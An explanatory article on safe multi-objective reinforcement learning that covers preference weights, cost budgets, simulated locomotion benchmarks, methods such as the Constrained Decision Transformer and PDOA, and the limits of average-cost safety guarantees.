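# Can safe multi-objective reinforcement learning be trusted beyond simulated locomotion?

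## What does it mean to adapt to preferences under safety limits?

Safe multi-objective reinforcement learning trains software to pursue several goals at once while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. It builds on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment and after each action receives a reward, a number for how good or bad the current situation is. The sum of the rewards over a whole run is the return, and the agent's goal, according to OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, is to maximize it. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on the state of the environment. The policy is now usually a neural network. For a walking robot, the state would include each joint's angle and speed, and the action would be a set of motor torques.

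Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several goals because people want different things from the same machine at different times. A delivery robot might prioritize speed in the morning and battery life in the evening, but it should not hit anyone at either time. Ideally, a user could specify a new trade-off between speed and battery use, and the trained policy would adapt without retraining while staying within the limit on harm.

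Researchers mostly study safe adaptation in simulators, programs that compute how a body would move. Gronauer (2022) gives the usual reasons in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. Data from a real robot is too expensive for learning from scratch, and a failure may break the robot or something near it. In simulation, a failure does no damage and the agent learns from it. A typical simulated task is a locomotion benchmark, in which a jointed body must move, usually forward. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of test tasks, includes a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker2d, a four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. Most of the evidence about safe adaptation comes from simulated bodies like these.

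### Several goals and a set of weights

The ordinary reward for HalfCheetah, one of the standard bodies, combines speed and energy use in proportions that the designers fixed in advance. As Felten, Alegre and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, different proportions can lead to very different optimal behaviour. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) therefore treats these parts as separate objectives. At each step, the multi-objective HalfCheetah produces two rewards, its forward speed and a penalty equal to the sum of its squared torques, so a policy has one return per objective instead of a single number.

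Preference weights combine the list of returns into a single number, the weighted return. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the weighted return is the sum of each return multiplied by its weight. The table shows three invented policies, each with a score for speed, a score for energy (less negative means less energy spent) and a cost that counts unsafe moments. The last three columns give the weighted return under different weights, with the weight on speed listed first.

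| Policy | Speed | Energy | Cost | 0.8/0.2 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | 30 | 6.4 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| B | 7 | −3 | 20 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Before accounting for the cost, A is best when the weight on speed is above 0.625, B is best between one third and 0.625, and C is best below one third. Someone who cares mostly about speed, at 0.8/0.2, therefore gets A. Equal weights give B, and 0.3/0.7 gives C.

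One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the three policies dominates another, because each faster policy uses more energy. Together they form a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the weights as an input and is meant to cover the whole front.

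To compare fronts, researchers usually compute the hypervolume, which is the objective space a front covers, measured from a poor reference point. With the reference at speed 0 and energy −10, policy A covers a rectangle 10 wide and 2 high, B one of 7 by 7 and C one of 3 by 9. Together they cover an area of 61, with overlaps counted once. A hypervolume means little outside its own task and reference point. In HalfCheetah, Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, report 5.77 million for policies trained on expert recordings, which is informative only when compared with the 5.79 million of the policies that made the recordings. The calculation leaves out the cost column, so policy A adds 6 to the area of 61 however much harm it does.

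The meaning of the weights also depends on the formula that uses them. The weighted sum is the common choice, but *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. This multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best achievable value by its weight, then minimises a smoothed version of the largest result. With little smoothing and no limit on cost, weights of 0.3/0.7 would pick B from the three policies under this rule, whereas the weighted sum picks C. A user setting the weights would therefore need to know which formula is in use.

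### Adding the budget

The limit on harm enters as a constraint. A cost is a second kind of signal, separate from the rewards, that measures harm or risk, and the budget, which many papers call the safety threshold, is the most of it that the designers allow. With weights $w_i$, returns $V_i$, costs $C_k$ and budgets $b_k$, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le b_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

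*An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form and notes that it becomes ordinary safe reinforcement learning with a single reward and ordinary MORL with no costs. Both $V$ and $C$ are normally averages over many runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still go over budget on a particular run.

If the budget is 25, policy A is excluded because its cost is 30. Weights of 0.8/0.2 now select B, as does every other setting that puts more than a third of the weight on speed. With a budget of 10, only C remains, so the weights make no difference. With a budget of 4, no policy qualifies. Lin and colleagues describe this last case as a practical difficulty, because the person who sets a threshold may not know whether any policy can meet it.

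Li and colleagues point out that if cost is treated as one more weighted objective, the chosen preference decides whether the policy is safe. Suppose the designers subtract 0.15 for each unit of cost. At 0.8/0.2, B scores 2.0 and A scores 1.9, so the agent uses B and stays within budget. If the user then asks for slightly more speed, 0.9/0.1, A scores 3.7 and B scores 3.0, so the agent returns to A, which has a cost of 30, although nobody changed the safety setting. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that designers cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. They also observe that safety usually has a saturation point past which a lower cost makes a system no safer in any useful sense. Designers can express that point with a budget but not with a weight. The argument for a separate constraint looks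 very strong for a policy whose weights are supposed to change.

Adapting to preferences under safety limits requires what Li and colleagues call the safe Pareto front, in which only policies that meet the constraints are compared with one another. They explain why it doesn't work to compute the ordinary Pareto front first and then remove the policies that are over budget. For example, a fourth policy, D, might have speed 9, energy −8 and cost 24. A dominates D because it is faster for the same energy, so D is not on the ordinary front. Removing A then leaves only B and C, even though D is within budget and scores 5.6 at 0.8/0.2, more than B's 5.0.

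### What can change after training

"Adaptation" can mean adjusting to a change in the preference weights, the safety budget or the environment, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others.

New preference weights leave the physics and the safety budget unchanged, so the policy has to find another point on the same safe front. Some methods need the weights before training begins and may need more interaction with the environment for each new set. Li and colleagues also give a method that explores once, before any weights are given, and then computes a policy for whatever weights are chosen later. A new budget, by contrast, moves the front itself. Lowering it from 25 to 10, for example, removed B as well as A.

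In both cases someone supplies a number that a policy can take as an input, but nobody supplies such a number for the environment. On a wet floor, policy B's cost might rise from 20 to 28, over the budget of 25, even though the weights and the budget haven't changed. The returns and costs in the formula all depend on how the environment responds to actions, so when those responses change, every entry in the table is out of date.

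Ray and colleagues proposed two transfer tests. The first changes the safety requirements but keeps the task, to see whether the agent adjusts quickly. In the second, the task changes under the same safety requirements, and the agent may forget its constraints while it learns the new objective.

### Weights are not comparisons

In related research, "preference" often means a judgement by a person, or a program standing in for one, about which of two behaviours or answers is better. A learning system can estimate a reward or a cost from many such judgements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) fits a cost function to comparisons using an extended Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one option over the other. It then trains a policy to limit the estimated cost. The method does not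 use trade-off weights between objectives.

Some work on language models combines human comparisons and preference weights in a single problem. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), reward models are learned from human comparisons, a vector of weights summing to one sets the trade-off among the soft objectives, and thresholds set minimums for the rest. If the comparisons are poor, the reward models will measure the objectives wrongly, and no choice of weights will reliably correct that.

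Users also don't have to enter the weights as numbers. Lin and colleagues infer them from a handful of demonstrations, reasoning that picking out examples of cautious driving is easier than working out which numbers produce it. The system still adapts to preference weights, but it may infer the wrong ones in this extra step.

### The standard test suites

Studies in this area repeatedly use six collections of tasks and data. Two have several rewards but no separate budget, and the other four have a single reward and costs that must stay under a budget. As they stand, none has both several rewards and a cost budget, so Lin and colleagues built their own constrained multi-objective environment to use alongside the usual ones.

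MO-Gymnasium is the main multi-objective library. Its tasks return a list of rewards at every step, and a small add-on from the Farama Foundation can turn any task into an ordinary single-reward one by combining the rewards with fixed weights. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium Documentation* lists 25 environments, only six of which involve running, hopping or swimming bodies. The rest include grid worlds, a robot arm, a lunar lander, a water reservoir where the agent must balance flooding against supply, and a highway. In the highway task, a car earns reward for speed and for keeping right and loses a point for crashing, but the task treats crashing as another objective and sets no limit on it.

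D4MORL is a dataset for offline learning, in which the agent learns from stored data and never acts during training. Zhu and colleagues collected 1.8 million trajectories from six simulated bodies, five with two objectives and one with three. The objectives conflict between speed and energy use in HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, and between running and jumping in the two-objective Hopper. Each trajectory is stored with the objective weights its policy was following. Half the trajectories come from expert policies and half from "amateur" ones, which are the same experts with their actions randomly disturbed at a fixed probability of 0.65. Later papers, including *FairDICE* (2025), test on this dataset.

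The first of the safety suites, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), is mostly about navigation. A point robot, a small car or a four-legged "Doggo" has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box across a cluttered floor, with a new layout in every episode. There are 18 environments with hazards and nine without. By default, the cost is 1 for any step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a policy passes if it is unsafe on no more than 2.5% of steps on average.

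In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and enlarged that suite. They kept the navigation tasks and added camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks, and a task in which two robot hands throw and catch a ball while keeping certain finger joints within set angles. They also added the velocity tasks, which make up much of the safe-locomotion evidence. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, a body such as Ant or Hopper should move as fast as possible in these tasks, but each step above a speed threshold incurs a cost of 1. Ji and colleagues caution that results from the suite may not carry over to complex safety-critical applications.

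Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym combines four agents (a ball, a car, a drone and an ant) with four tasks (circling, gathering, reaching goals and running between two boundaries) to make 16 environments. It measures safety only at the end of training, which makes sense if training happens in a simulator and only the finished policy runs on a robot.

DSRL is the safety counterpart of D4MORL. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) recorded more than 75,000 trajectories on 38 tasks. Sixteen move a point robot or a car through Safety-Gymnasium courses, eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, nine are driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, and five are velocity tasks. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses all 38. Earlier safety studies tested at one budget, while the DSRL protocol uses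 several. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the usual budgets as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks.

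## How does a trained policy adapt to a new preference or safety limit?

An engineer who needs a robot to work at safety budgets of 20, 40 and 80 could train three policies and switch between them. This becomes impractical when users can also choose any preference weights, so researchers train one adjustable policy or a stored family of policies. The user then gives the weights or budget as numbers, or the system infers them from examples of the behaviour the user wants. Training has normally finished by then, so the system adapts by selecting from the range of behaviour already learned.

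### Giving the policy the weights

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) describes an early deep-learning version. Its network takes the state and the preference weights as input and estimates one return per objective for each available action. The agent then picks the action with the best weighted total. The training rule also applies what the agent learns under one preference to others. For example, an agent training for speed may find a gait that would suit someone who wants to save energy. An ordinary update for the energy-saving weights uses only the network's estimates under those weights, so it can miss the gait. The paper's update searches the estimates under all weights and uses whichever is best for the energy-saving weights.

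Robots choose from a continuous range of torques, so their policies usually involve two networks, an actor and a critic. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026), the actor takes the state and the preference weights and produces an action. The critic takes the state, the action and the weights and estimates a future return for each objective. The agent stores every step it takes, and each training update draws some of these steps and a random set of weights. The update moves the critic's estimates closer to the rewards that actually followed, then shifts the actor towards actions that score better under the sampled weights. The agent stores a separate reward for each objective instead of a weighted total, so it can reuse the same step with any weights.

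A user can enter weights that weren't used in training, and the network should produce a sensible intermediate policy. Kubo and colleagues point out that earlier single-network methods typically assume this smooth interpolation without checking it. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that single-network policies often fail to recover the whole Pareto front, both because combining the objectives into one number too early makes their training signals interfere and because the network's internal representations of different preferences can collapse together. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that a single network may respond to unfamiliar weights with a dominated policy.

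The weighted sum can miss compromises even without a neural network. In the earlier example, policy A scored 10 for speed and −8 for energy, and policy B scored 7 and −3. A compromise halfway between them would score 8.5 and −5.5. It ties with both when the weight on speed is exactly 0.625, and at every other weight it scores lower than one of them. A user who slowly raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.65 therefore sees the robot switch abruptly from B to A, and without a budget the cost jumps from 20 to 30. Kubo and colleagues found the same pattern in a problem with four states and two actions, where the weighted sum recovered only the corners of the front across 100 sets of weights.

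The smooth Tchebycheff formula can reach the points in between. With little smoothing, weights of 0.75/0.25 select the compromise. Kubo and colleagues prove that, under this formula, each set of weights leads to exactly one combination of returns, and that a small change in the weights changes those returns by at most a proportionate amount. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions and weights that stay away from zero. It does not cover the neural networks that run on robots, although the formula did well in the team's experiments with neural networks.

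### Giving the policy the budget

A policy can also take a budget as an input, but adding the input alone works badly. Two methods from 2023 show what else is necessary.

The Constrained Decision Transformer, introduced by Liu, Guo and colleagues in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), learns entirely from recorded runs. It chooses actions by predicting them, using the same kind of network as a GPT language model. For every step of a recorded run, the researchers compute how much reward the robot went on to collect and how much cost it went on to incur. The network receives these two totals along with recent states and actions, and learns to predict the recorded action. For example, it learns what a robot does when it is about to collect 80 more reward and incur 10 more cost.

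A user gives the policy a desired reward and a cost budget as starting totals. The program then subtracts each reward and each cost as it arrives, so with a budget of 10, one unsafe step leaves a target of 9. *CORMA* (2026), a successor for tasks with several constraints, describes the same countdown as its starting point. The countdown lets the policy respond to how much of the budget it has already used, which a fixed budget input would not. But it doesn't enforce the limit. If the robot has used up its budget and takes another unsafe step, the target becomes −1, a total that no recorded run could have, and the network still outputs an action.

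Users can also ask for combinations that no policy can deliver, such as a reward of 100 at a cost of 10 when the best recorded run within that cost earned only 70. It is then unclear whether the network will pursue the reward or stay within the cost limit. To resolve this, Liu, Guo and colleagues sample impossible requests, find the recorded run with the highest reward within each requested cost, and add a copy of that run to the training data, labelled with the impossible request. The network learns to respond to impossible requests by imitating the best run within the cost limit. A few recorded runs may combine high reward and low cost through luck, so the researchers filter out these outliers before copying any runs.

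The researchers tested the Constrained Decision Transformer on five running and circling tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym with a cost budget of 10, averaging over three training seeds and 20 episodes per seed. The average cost was 72% of the budget, and no task's average exceeded it. The only other method to stay within budget on every task imitated safe runs, and it earned less reward, 71 against 83 on a scale where the best recorded run scores 100. A plain decision transformer with a cost target averaged 4.4 times the budget and reached almost 12 times on one task. Without the relabelled runs, the Constrained Decision Transformer averaged 1.5 times the budget. When the researchers varied the cost target after training, the actual cost rose and fell with it, but levelled off for targets above any cost in the data.

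Yao, a co-author of that work, led the second method, which learns by acting in a simulator. In constraint-conditioned policy optimisation, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect experience at only three budgets, 20, 40 and 60, and train a policy to cover the others. The critic makes this possible by splitting each value estimate into two parts:

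$$Q(s,a \mid \epsilon) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(\epsilon).$$

Here $\psi$ describes the state and action, and $z$ describes the budget $\epsilon$. If $z$ changes smoothly with $\epsilon$, the critic can estimate rewards and costs at a budget of 30 without any data collected at that budget.

The policy then learns from these estimates. For each of many sampled budgets, the algorithm works out an improved version of the current policy, in which an action's probability grows with

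$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid\epsilon)-\lambda\, Q_c(s,a\mid\epsilon)}{\eta}\right),$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on cost, and $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves in one update. The algorithm solves a small optimisation problem to find both numbers for each budget, and a tighter budget generally calls for a higher price. Finally, a single network learns to imitate all of these improved policies, with the budget as an input.

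Yao and colleagues tested 13 budgets from 10 to 70, ten of which were not used in training. The table gives the average amount by which the cost exceeded the budget, counting runs within budget as zero. The comparison methods used two standard algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. They either added the budget to SAC-Lagrangian's state input or blended the actions of two policies that TRPO-Lagrangian had trained at fixed budgets.

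| Task | Constraint-conditioned policy | Budget as a plain input | Blend of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 0.22 |

The constraint-conditioned policy clearly beats a plain budget input and leads overall, but it had its worst result on Ant-Run. That exception matters because the ant is the only legged body in the set. Blending two policies kept the overshoot on Ant-Run to 0.22, with about 5% less reward. Yao and colleagues write that all the baselines generalised poorly on the drone and ant tasks, which doesn't fit the 0.22 overshoot.

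They also derive an upper bound on the overshoot at untested budgets, which shrinks as the number of training budgets grows. The bound assumes that the value estimates split into the two parts above, that $z$ is close to a polynomial in the budget, and that the training budgets are evenly spaced. Even if all three assumptions hold, some overshoot is still possible.

### Inferring the request from examples

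Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation (PDOA), which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, estimates from a small set of demonstrations which weights the demonstrator was following. Each demonstration is a single step that records the state, the action taken, the next state, and the resulting rewards and costs. The user does not have to supply weights or a budget.

Lin and colleagues first train a family of policies offline, from recorded data, using two existing methods. In MODF, a policy that takes the weights as an input learns to choose actions with a high weighted return, while an extra term keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. This matters because the critic has no data on actions that nobody tried. The alternative, MORvS, trains a policy to imitate recorded actions given the weights and a target return for each objective.

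To handle safety, PDOA treats each cost as another objective with its sign reversed, so a robot with rewards for speed and energy and one cost has three weights. This is justified because a constrained problem has an equivalent form in which each cost is multiplied by a weight, like the multiplier $\lambda$ above, and a tighter budget corresponds to a larger weight. Further assumptions are needed to guarantee that solving the converted problem keeps costs within budget. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead turn the objectives into constraints and add them to the existing safety constraints. Recorded runs don't include a weight on cost, so Lin and colleagues approximate one. Suppose that a run earned 40 and 30 on its two rewards and had a cost of 20, and that the worst run in the data had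 a cost of 50. The run's cost is 30 below the worst, so its three scores are 40, 30 and 30. These sum to 100, so its weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

When the demonstrations arrive, PDOA scores candidate weights $\omega$ against them. Leaving aside a term for how common the weights were in the training data, the score averages the following quantity over the demonstrated steps:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s,\omega)\;-\;\delta\,\big\lVert Q(s,a,\omega)-\big(r+\gamma V(s',\omega)\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

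The first part is the action likelihood, which is high if the policy with weights $\omega$ would probably have taken the demonstrated action $a$ in state $s$. For example, a demonstrator who slows down before a turn is unlikely to be following weights that favor speed almost exclusively.

The second part is the temporal-difference error. It compares the critic's estimate before the step, $Q$, with the rewards $r$ from the step plus the discounted estimate $V$ for the next state $s'$. If the critic has learned a lot about such steps under weights $\omega$, the two should be close. A large gap suggests that the step is unusual under $\omega$, which is evidence against those weights. The constant $\delta$ sets how much this error counts, and it is only 0.01 in the MODF version.

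PDOA fits a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, so that likely weights fall near the centre, instead of just keeping the candidate with the best score. The fitting takes 1,000 small updates, each using 64 sampled sets of weights. The policy network stays fixed throughout. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage over retraining on the demonstrations, because a few examples cannot damage a policy whose parameters don't change.

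With no costs, the means become the weights after rescaling to sum to one. With costs, an error in one direction is more dangerous than in the other, since too low a weight on cost produces a policy that takes more risk than the demonstrator did. PDOA therefore raises the cost weights using conditional value at risk, the average of the worst part of a distribution. Here the worst part is the fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution with the highest weights on cost. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is

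$$b=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve.

If the cost weight has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and $\alpha = 0.1$, the
increase is calculated as follows. The top tenth of a standard normal distribution begins at 1.28, where the density is 0.1755. Dividing by 0.1 gives 1.755, and multiplying by 0.05 gives about 0.088, which raises the cost weight from 0.30 to about 0.388. If the weights for speed and energy are 0.40 and 0.30, the three weights now sum to 1.088, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.368 for speed, 0.276 for energy and 0.356 for cost. Rescaling removes more than a third of the increase. The added caution doesn't change the ratio of speed to energy, which is the user's main trade-off.

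Lin and colleagues used a much milder setting, $\alpha = 0.7$, in their own safety experiments. With the same mean and standard deviation, it raises the cost weight only to about 0.325, or 0.317 after rescaling. More demonstrations normally shrink the standard deviation and therefore the correction, which is reasonable when the only problem is too few demonstrations. But if the policy family or the critic is wrong in a way that more demonstrations don't reveal, the standard deviation can be small while the mean is badly off, and the correction then offers little protection.

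PDOA also produces a set of weights rather than a numerical budget, and the MODF policy that uses them does not track costs during a run. If costs happen to be high early in a run, a Constrained Decision Transformer receives a smaller remaining budget as input, whereas PDOA's policy keeps using the same weights.

### How well the inference worked

Lin and colleagues tested PDOA on three groups of tasks. For each target (a set of weights, a budget, or both), they ran the adapted policy for five trajectories, and they repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. Some of the comparison methods received the true target as an input, so the results show how much performance PDOA loses by inferring it.

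The tasks without a budget came from D4MORL and used five simulated bodies, with targets spaced 0.01 apart. PDOA matched the average weighted return and hypervolume of the original MODF and MORvS policies when those were given the correct weights. Its inferred weights were also close to the true ones, especially with MODF. Two alternatives that learned from the same demonstrations did worse. Fine-tuning a policy on the demonstrations barely changed its behaviour, and a transformer that took them as a prompt covered only part of the Pareto front.

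The safety experiments used eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks from DSRL, with six budgets each, and compared PDOA with the Constrained Decision Transformer, which was given the true budget. PDOA with MODF came close to it on cost and matched or exceeded it on reward in some cases, but sometimes exceeded very tight budgets. PDOA with MORvS did poorly because MORvS has to predict an achievable return for each set of weights, and the DSRL data contains many mediocre runs. PDOA's safety therefore depends heavily on the policy family it uses.

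The third group is the closest to the full problem of several rewards and a budget. Lin and colleagues added a speed limit, like those in Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, to multi-objective versions of Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They combined target weights 0.1 apart with six budgets, ranging from 10 to 250 for most bodies. To find the best achievable result, they tried a fine grid of weights for the MODF policy and kept the best performer. PDOA came close to that result, with what they describe as few constraint violations. They reported the highest cost across all tested preferences at each budget, which is stricter than reporting an average because an average could hide one unsafe setting among several safe ones.

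A few violations remained, but in further tests on some of the tasks, making the conditional-value-at-risk step more cautious reduced and eventually eliminated them. This suggests the correction works as intended, but a user without a known budget has no obvious way to tell how much caution is enough. The evaluation also used only 15 runs per target (five trajectories for each of three seeds), which is enough to estimate the average cost roughly but not to detect a rare, serious failure.

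PDOA needed few examples to adapt. The default was 128 steps drawn from two recorded trajectories. With only 16 steps, the adapted policies were still varied and mostly safe, although more examples improved the results. The examples were convenient, however, because Lin and colleagues drew them from the same collections of simulated runs that supplied the training data, setting the chosen runs aside before training. For the safety tasks, they picked the runs with the highest reward among those that stayed within the target budget. A person demonstrating cautious driving would be less consistent and might handle the car in ways that no policy in the family could reproduce. The experiments show that PDOA can use a few steps to identify which policy of its own kind produced them, which is easier than working out what a person wants.

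Lin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing demonstrations may still take expertise and that the updates at deployment add delay. They advise against using the method where a system must respond quickly or adapt often, and say it needs more work before anyone uses it where safety is critical.

### What later methods added

PDOA can only choose among the policies that training gives it, so better coverage of the possible trade-offs would help it. Much of the work since 2024 has tried to improve this coverage. C-MORL, presented by Liu, Xu and colleagues at a conference in 2025, goes back to storing a set of policies instead of using a single adjustable one. It first trains a handful of policies at fixed weights, for instance six policies at intervals of 0.2. It then finds gaps in the front and starts from the policies beside them. From each one, it improves one objective while keeping every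 other return above a set fraction of its previous value, and adds the resulting policies to the set. When a user supplies new weights, C-MORL selects the stored policy with the highest weighted return, without further training.

C-MORL had the largest hypervolume on all ten of its benchmarks. Liu, Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 35%, but against the best competitor on each task the largest gain was about 18%, and on the two-objective Ant it was 1%, well within the variation between runs. The stronger result is on scale, since three of the five competing methods failed to finish a nine-objective building-heating task within 100 hours. C-MORL stands for Constrained MORL, but its constraints are minimum returns that keep training from sacrificing one objective for another, and it has no safety limit. An engineer could delete the stored policies that exceed a limit, but, as with any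 ordinary Pareto front, the set may never have included the best safe policy.

*COLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single adjustable policy and addresses the interference between preferences. It gives all preferences a shared internal representation, so the network doesn't have to relearn how the body moves for each one. It also adds a term to the critic's training that limits interference when preferences would change the critic's estimates in opposite directions.

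Kubo and colleagues later compared both methods with their own. Among four methods that learn without a model of the environment, COLA tied for the best average rank in hypervolume across eight continuous-control tasks. C-MORL did less well on eight other tasks with discrete actions, with an average rank of 4.1 out of six methods, against 1.75 for the best of Kubo and colleagues' methods. C-MORL's strongest results had come from continuous control, so this mainly shows that a lead on one set of tasks need not carry over to another. In other 2026 work, Ambadkar and colleagues propose D3PO, which reorganises training to avoid the two failures they identified. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds a training task taken from methods that prepare an agent for any possible reward. All of these methods concern the weights on rewards, and none includes the cost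 budget that PDOA was designed to infer.

*MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) does deal with safety, through a single number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. Lower values should give safer routes. The method is built for planning, so it outputs a series of waypoints from a start to a goal, and a separate controller moves the robot along them. To label the training data, MoMo again uses conditional value at risk, this time averaging the highest step-by-step costs in each recorded run. An ordinary average would blur the difference between cautious and risky runs, because both contain long stretches with no danger. Syed and colleagues then scale the results so that the most cautious run in the data gets 0 and the riskiest gets 1.

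The dial changes two parts of the planner: the internal map, in which states that lead quickly to one another lie close together, and the rule for how the robot is likely to move through that map. At a cautious setting, a spot beside an obstacle is no longer a likely next step. Syed and colleagues tested the planner in six simulated environments, with a moving point, a drone, a four-legged ant and a robot arm. Turning the dial up produced steadily riskier waypoints. The rank correlation between the setting and the cost was 0.99 for the point among four obstacles, 0.87 for the drone and 0.82 for the ant. One version that simply appended the setting to the state gave a slightly higher correlation for the ant, 0.87, but much less accurate waypoints.

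A dial is easier to use than a budget because a user can set it without knowing what any particular cost means, but it gives less assurance of safety. The costs in these tests are calculated for the planned waypoints, so a controller that cuts a corner could incur others. And because the scale comes from the recorded runs, a setting of 0 means behaviour like the most cautious run in the data, which may itself have been risky.

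## What do the safety guarantees promise?

The adapted policies described so far were judged by their average cost per episode. Most theorems in safe reinforcement learning concern the same average, so a policy can be proven to meet its limit and still do serious harm in some episodes. How much harm is possible depends on the kind of limit in the theorem.

### Kinds of limit

Suppose two robots work in episodes of 1,000 steps, with Safety Gym's budget of 25 unsafe steps. The steady robot brushes against something on 20 steps of every episode, at random moments. The erratic robot has no unsafe steps in 98% of episodes but spends every step of the other 2% in a danger zone. Both average 20 unsafe steps per episode. The table shows whether each robot meets five of the seven constraint types that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) define in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*,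 with thresholds invented for the example.

| Limit | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of at most 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Average cost of at most 0.025 at each step | Passes | Passes |
| Total of at most 25 in every episode | Passes | Fails |
| Any unsafe step in at most 5% of episodes | Fails | Passes |
| No unsafe step, ever | Fails | Fails |

The limit applies to each step rather than to the total, but it is still an average over episodes. The erratic robot meets it because any given step is unsafe in only 2% of episodes. The steady robot may be the worse of the two if an unsafe step means a scuffed box, but if it means a person under the robot, the relevant limit is on the probability of any violation.

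Designers can turn a limit on that probability into a limit on the average, since the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the average number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues describe this as a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. To keep the probability below 1% this way, designers would have to keep the average below 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, a limit 2,500 times tighter than Safety Gym's. The erratic robot has only a 2% chance of a violation, but its average is 1,000 times higher than a limit of 0.02 would allow.

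The average also depends on when the harm happens and where the robot starts. Many theorems discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start. A robot might average a cost of 1 per episode when it starts in an empty corridor and 15 when it starts in a crowded one. If a fifth of its episodes start in the crowd, it averages 3.8 and stays within a limit of 5. If half do, the same policy averages 8 and exceeds the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which the best policy within the limit changes with the mix of starting states. Without a cost limit, a problem with finitely many states always has one policy that is best from every start.

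### During learning and after it

Any of these limits can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy that runs during training. The difference matters for a robot that keeps learning while it works. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with the strictest version, in which the constraint must hold with probability one even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as applications.

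*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker but more practical guarantee. Its algorithm considers only changes to the policy that should keep the constraint satisfied, and moves in the direction closest to the one that would most improve reward. The constraint can limit either the average cost or the probability of a violation. If the first policy is safe, with high probability every later one exceeds the limit by no more than a fixed amount, which depends on the bias in the algorithm's estimates and on sampling error. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks towards that amount over later policies.

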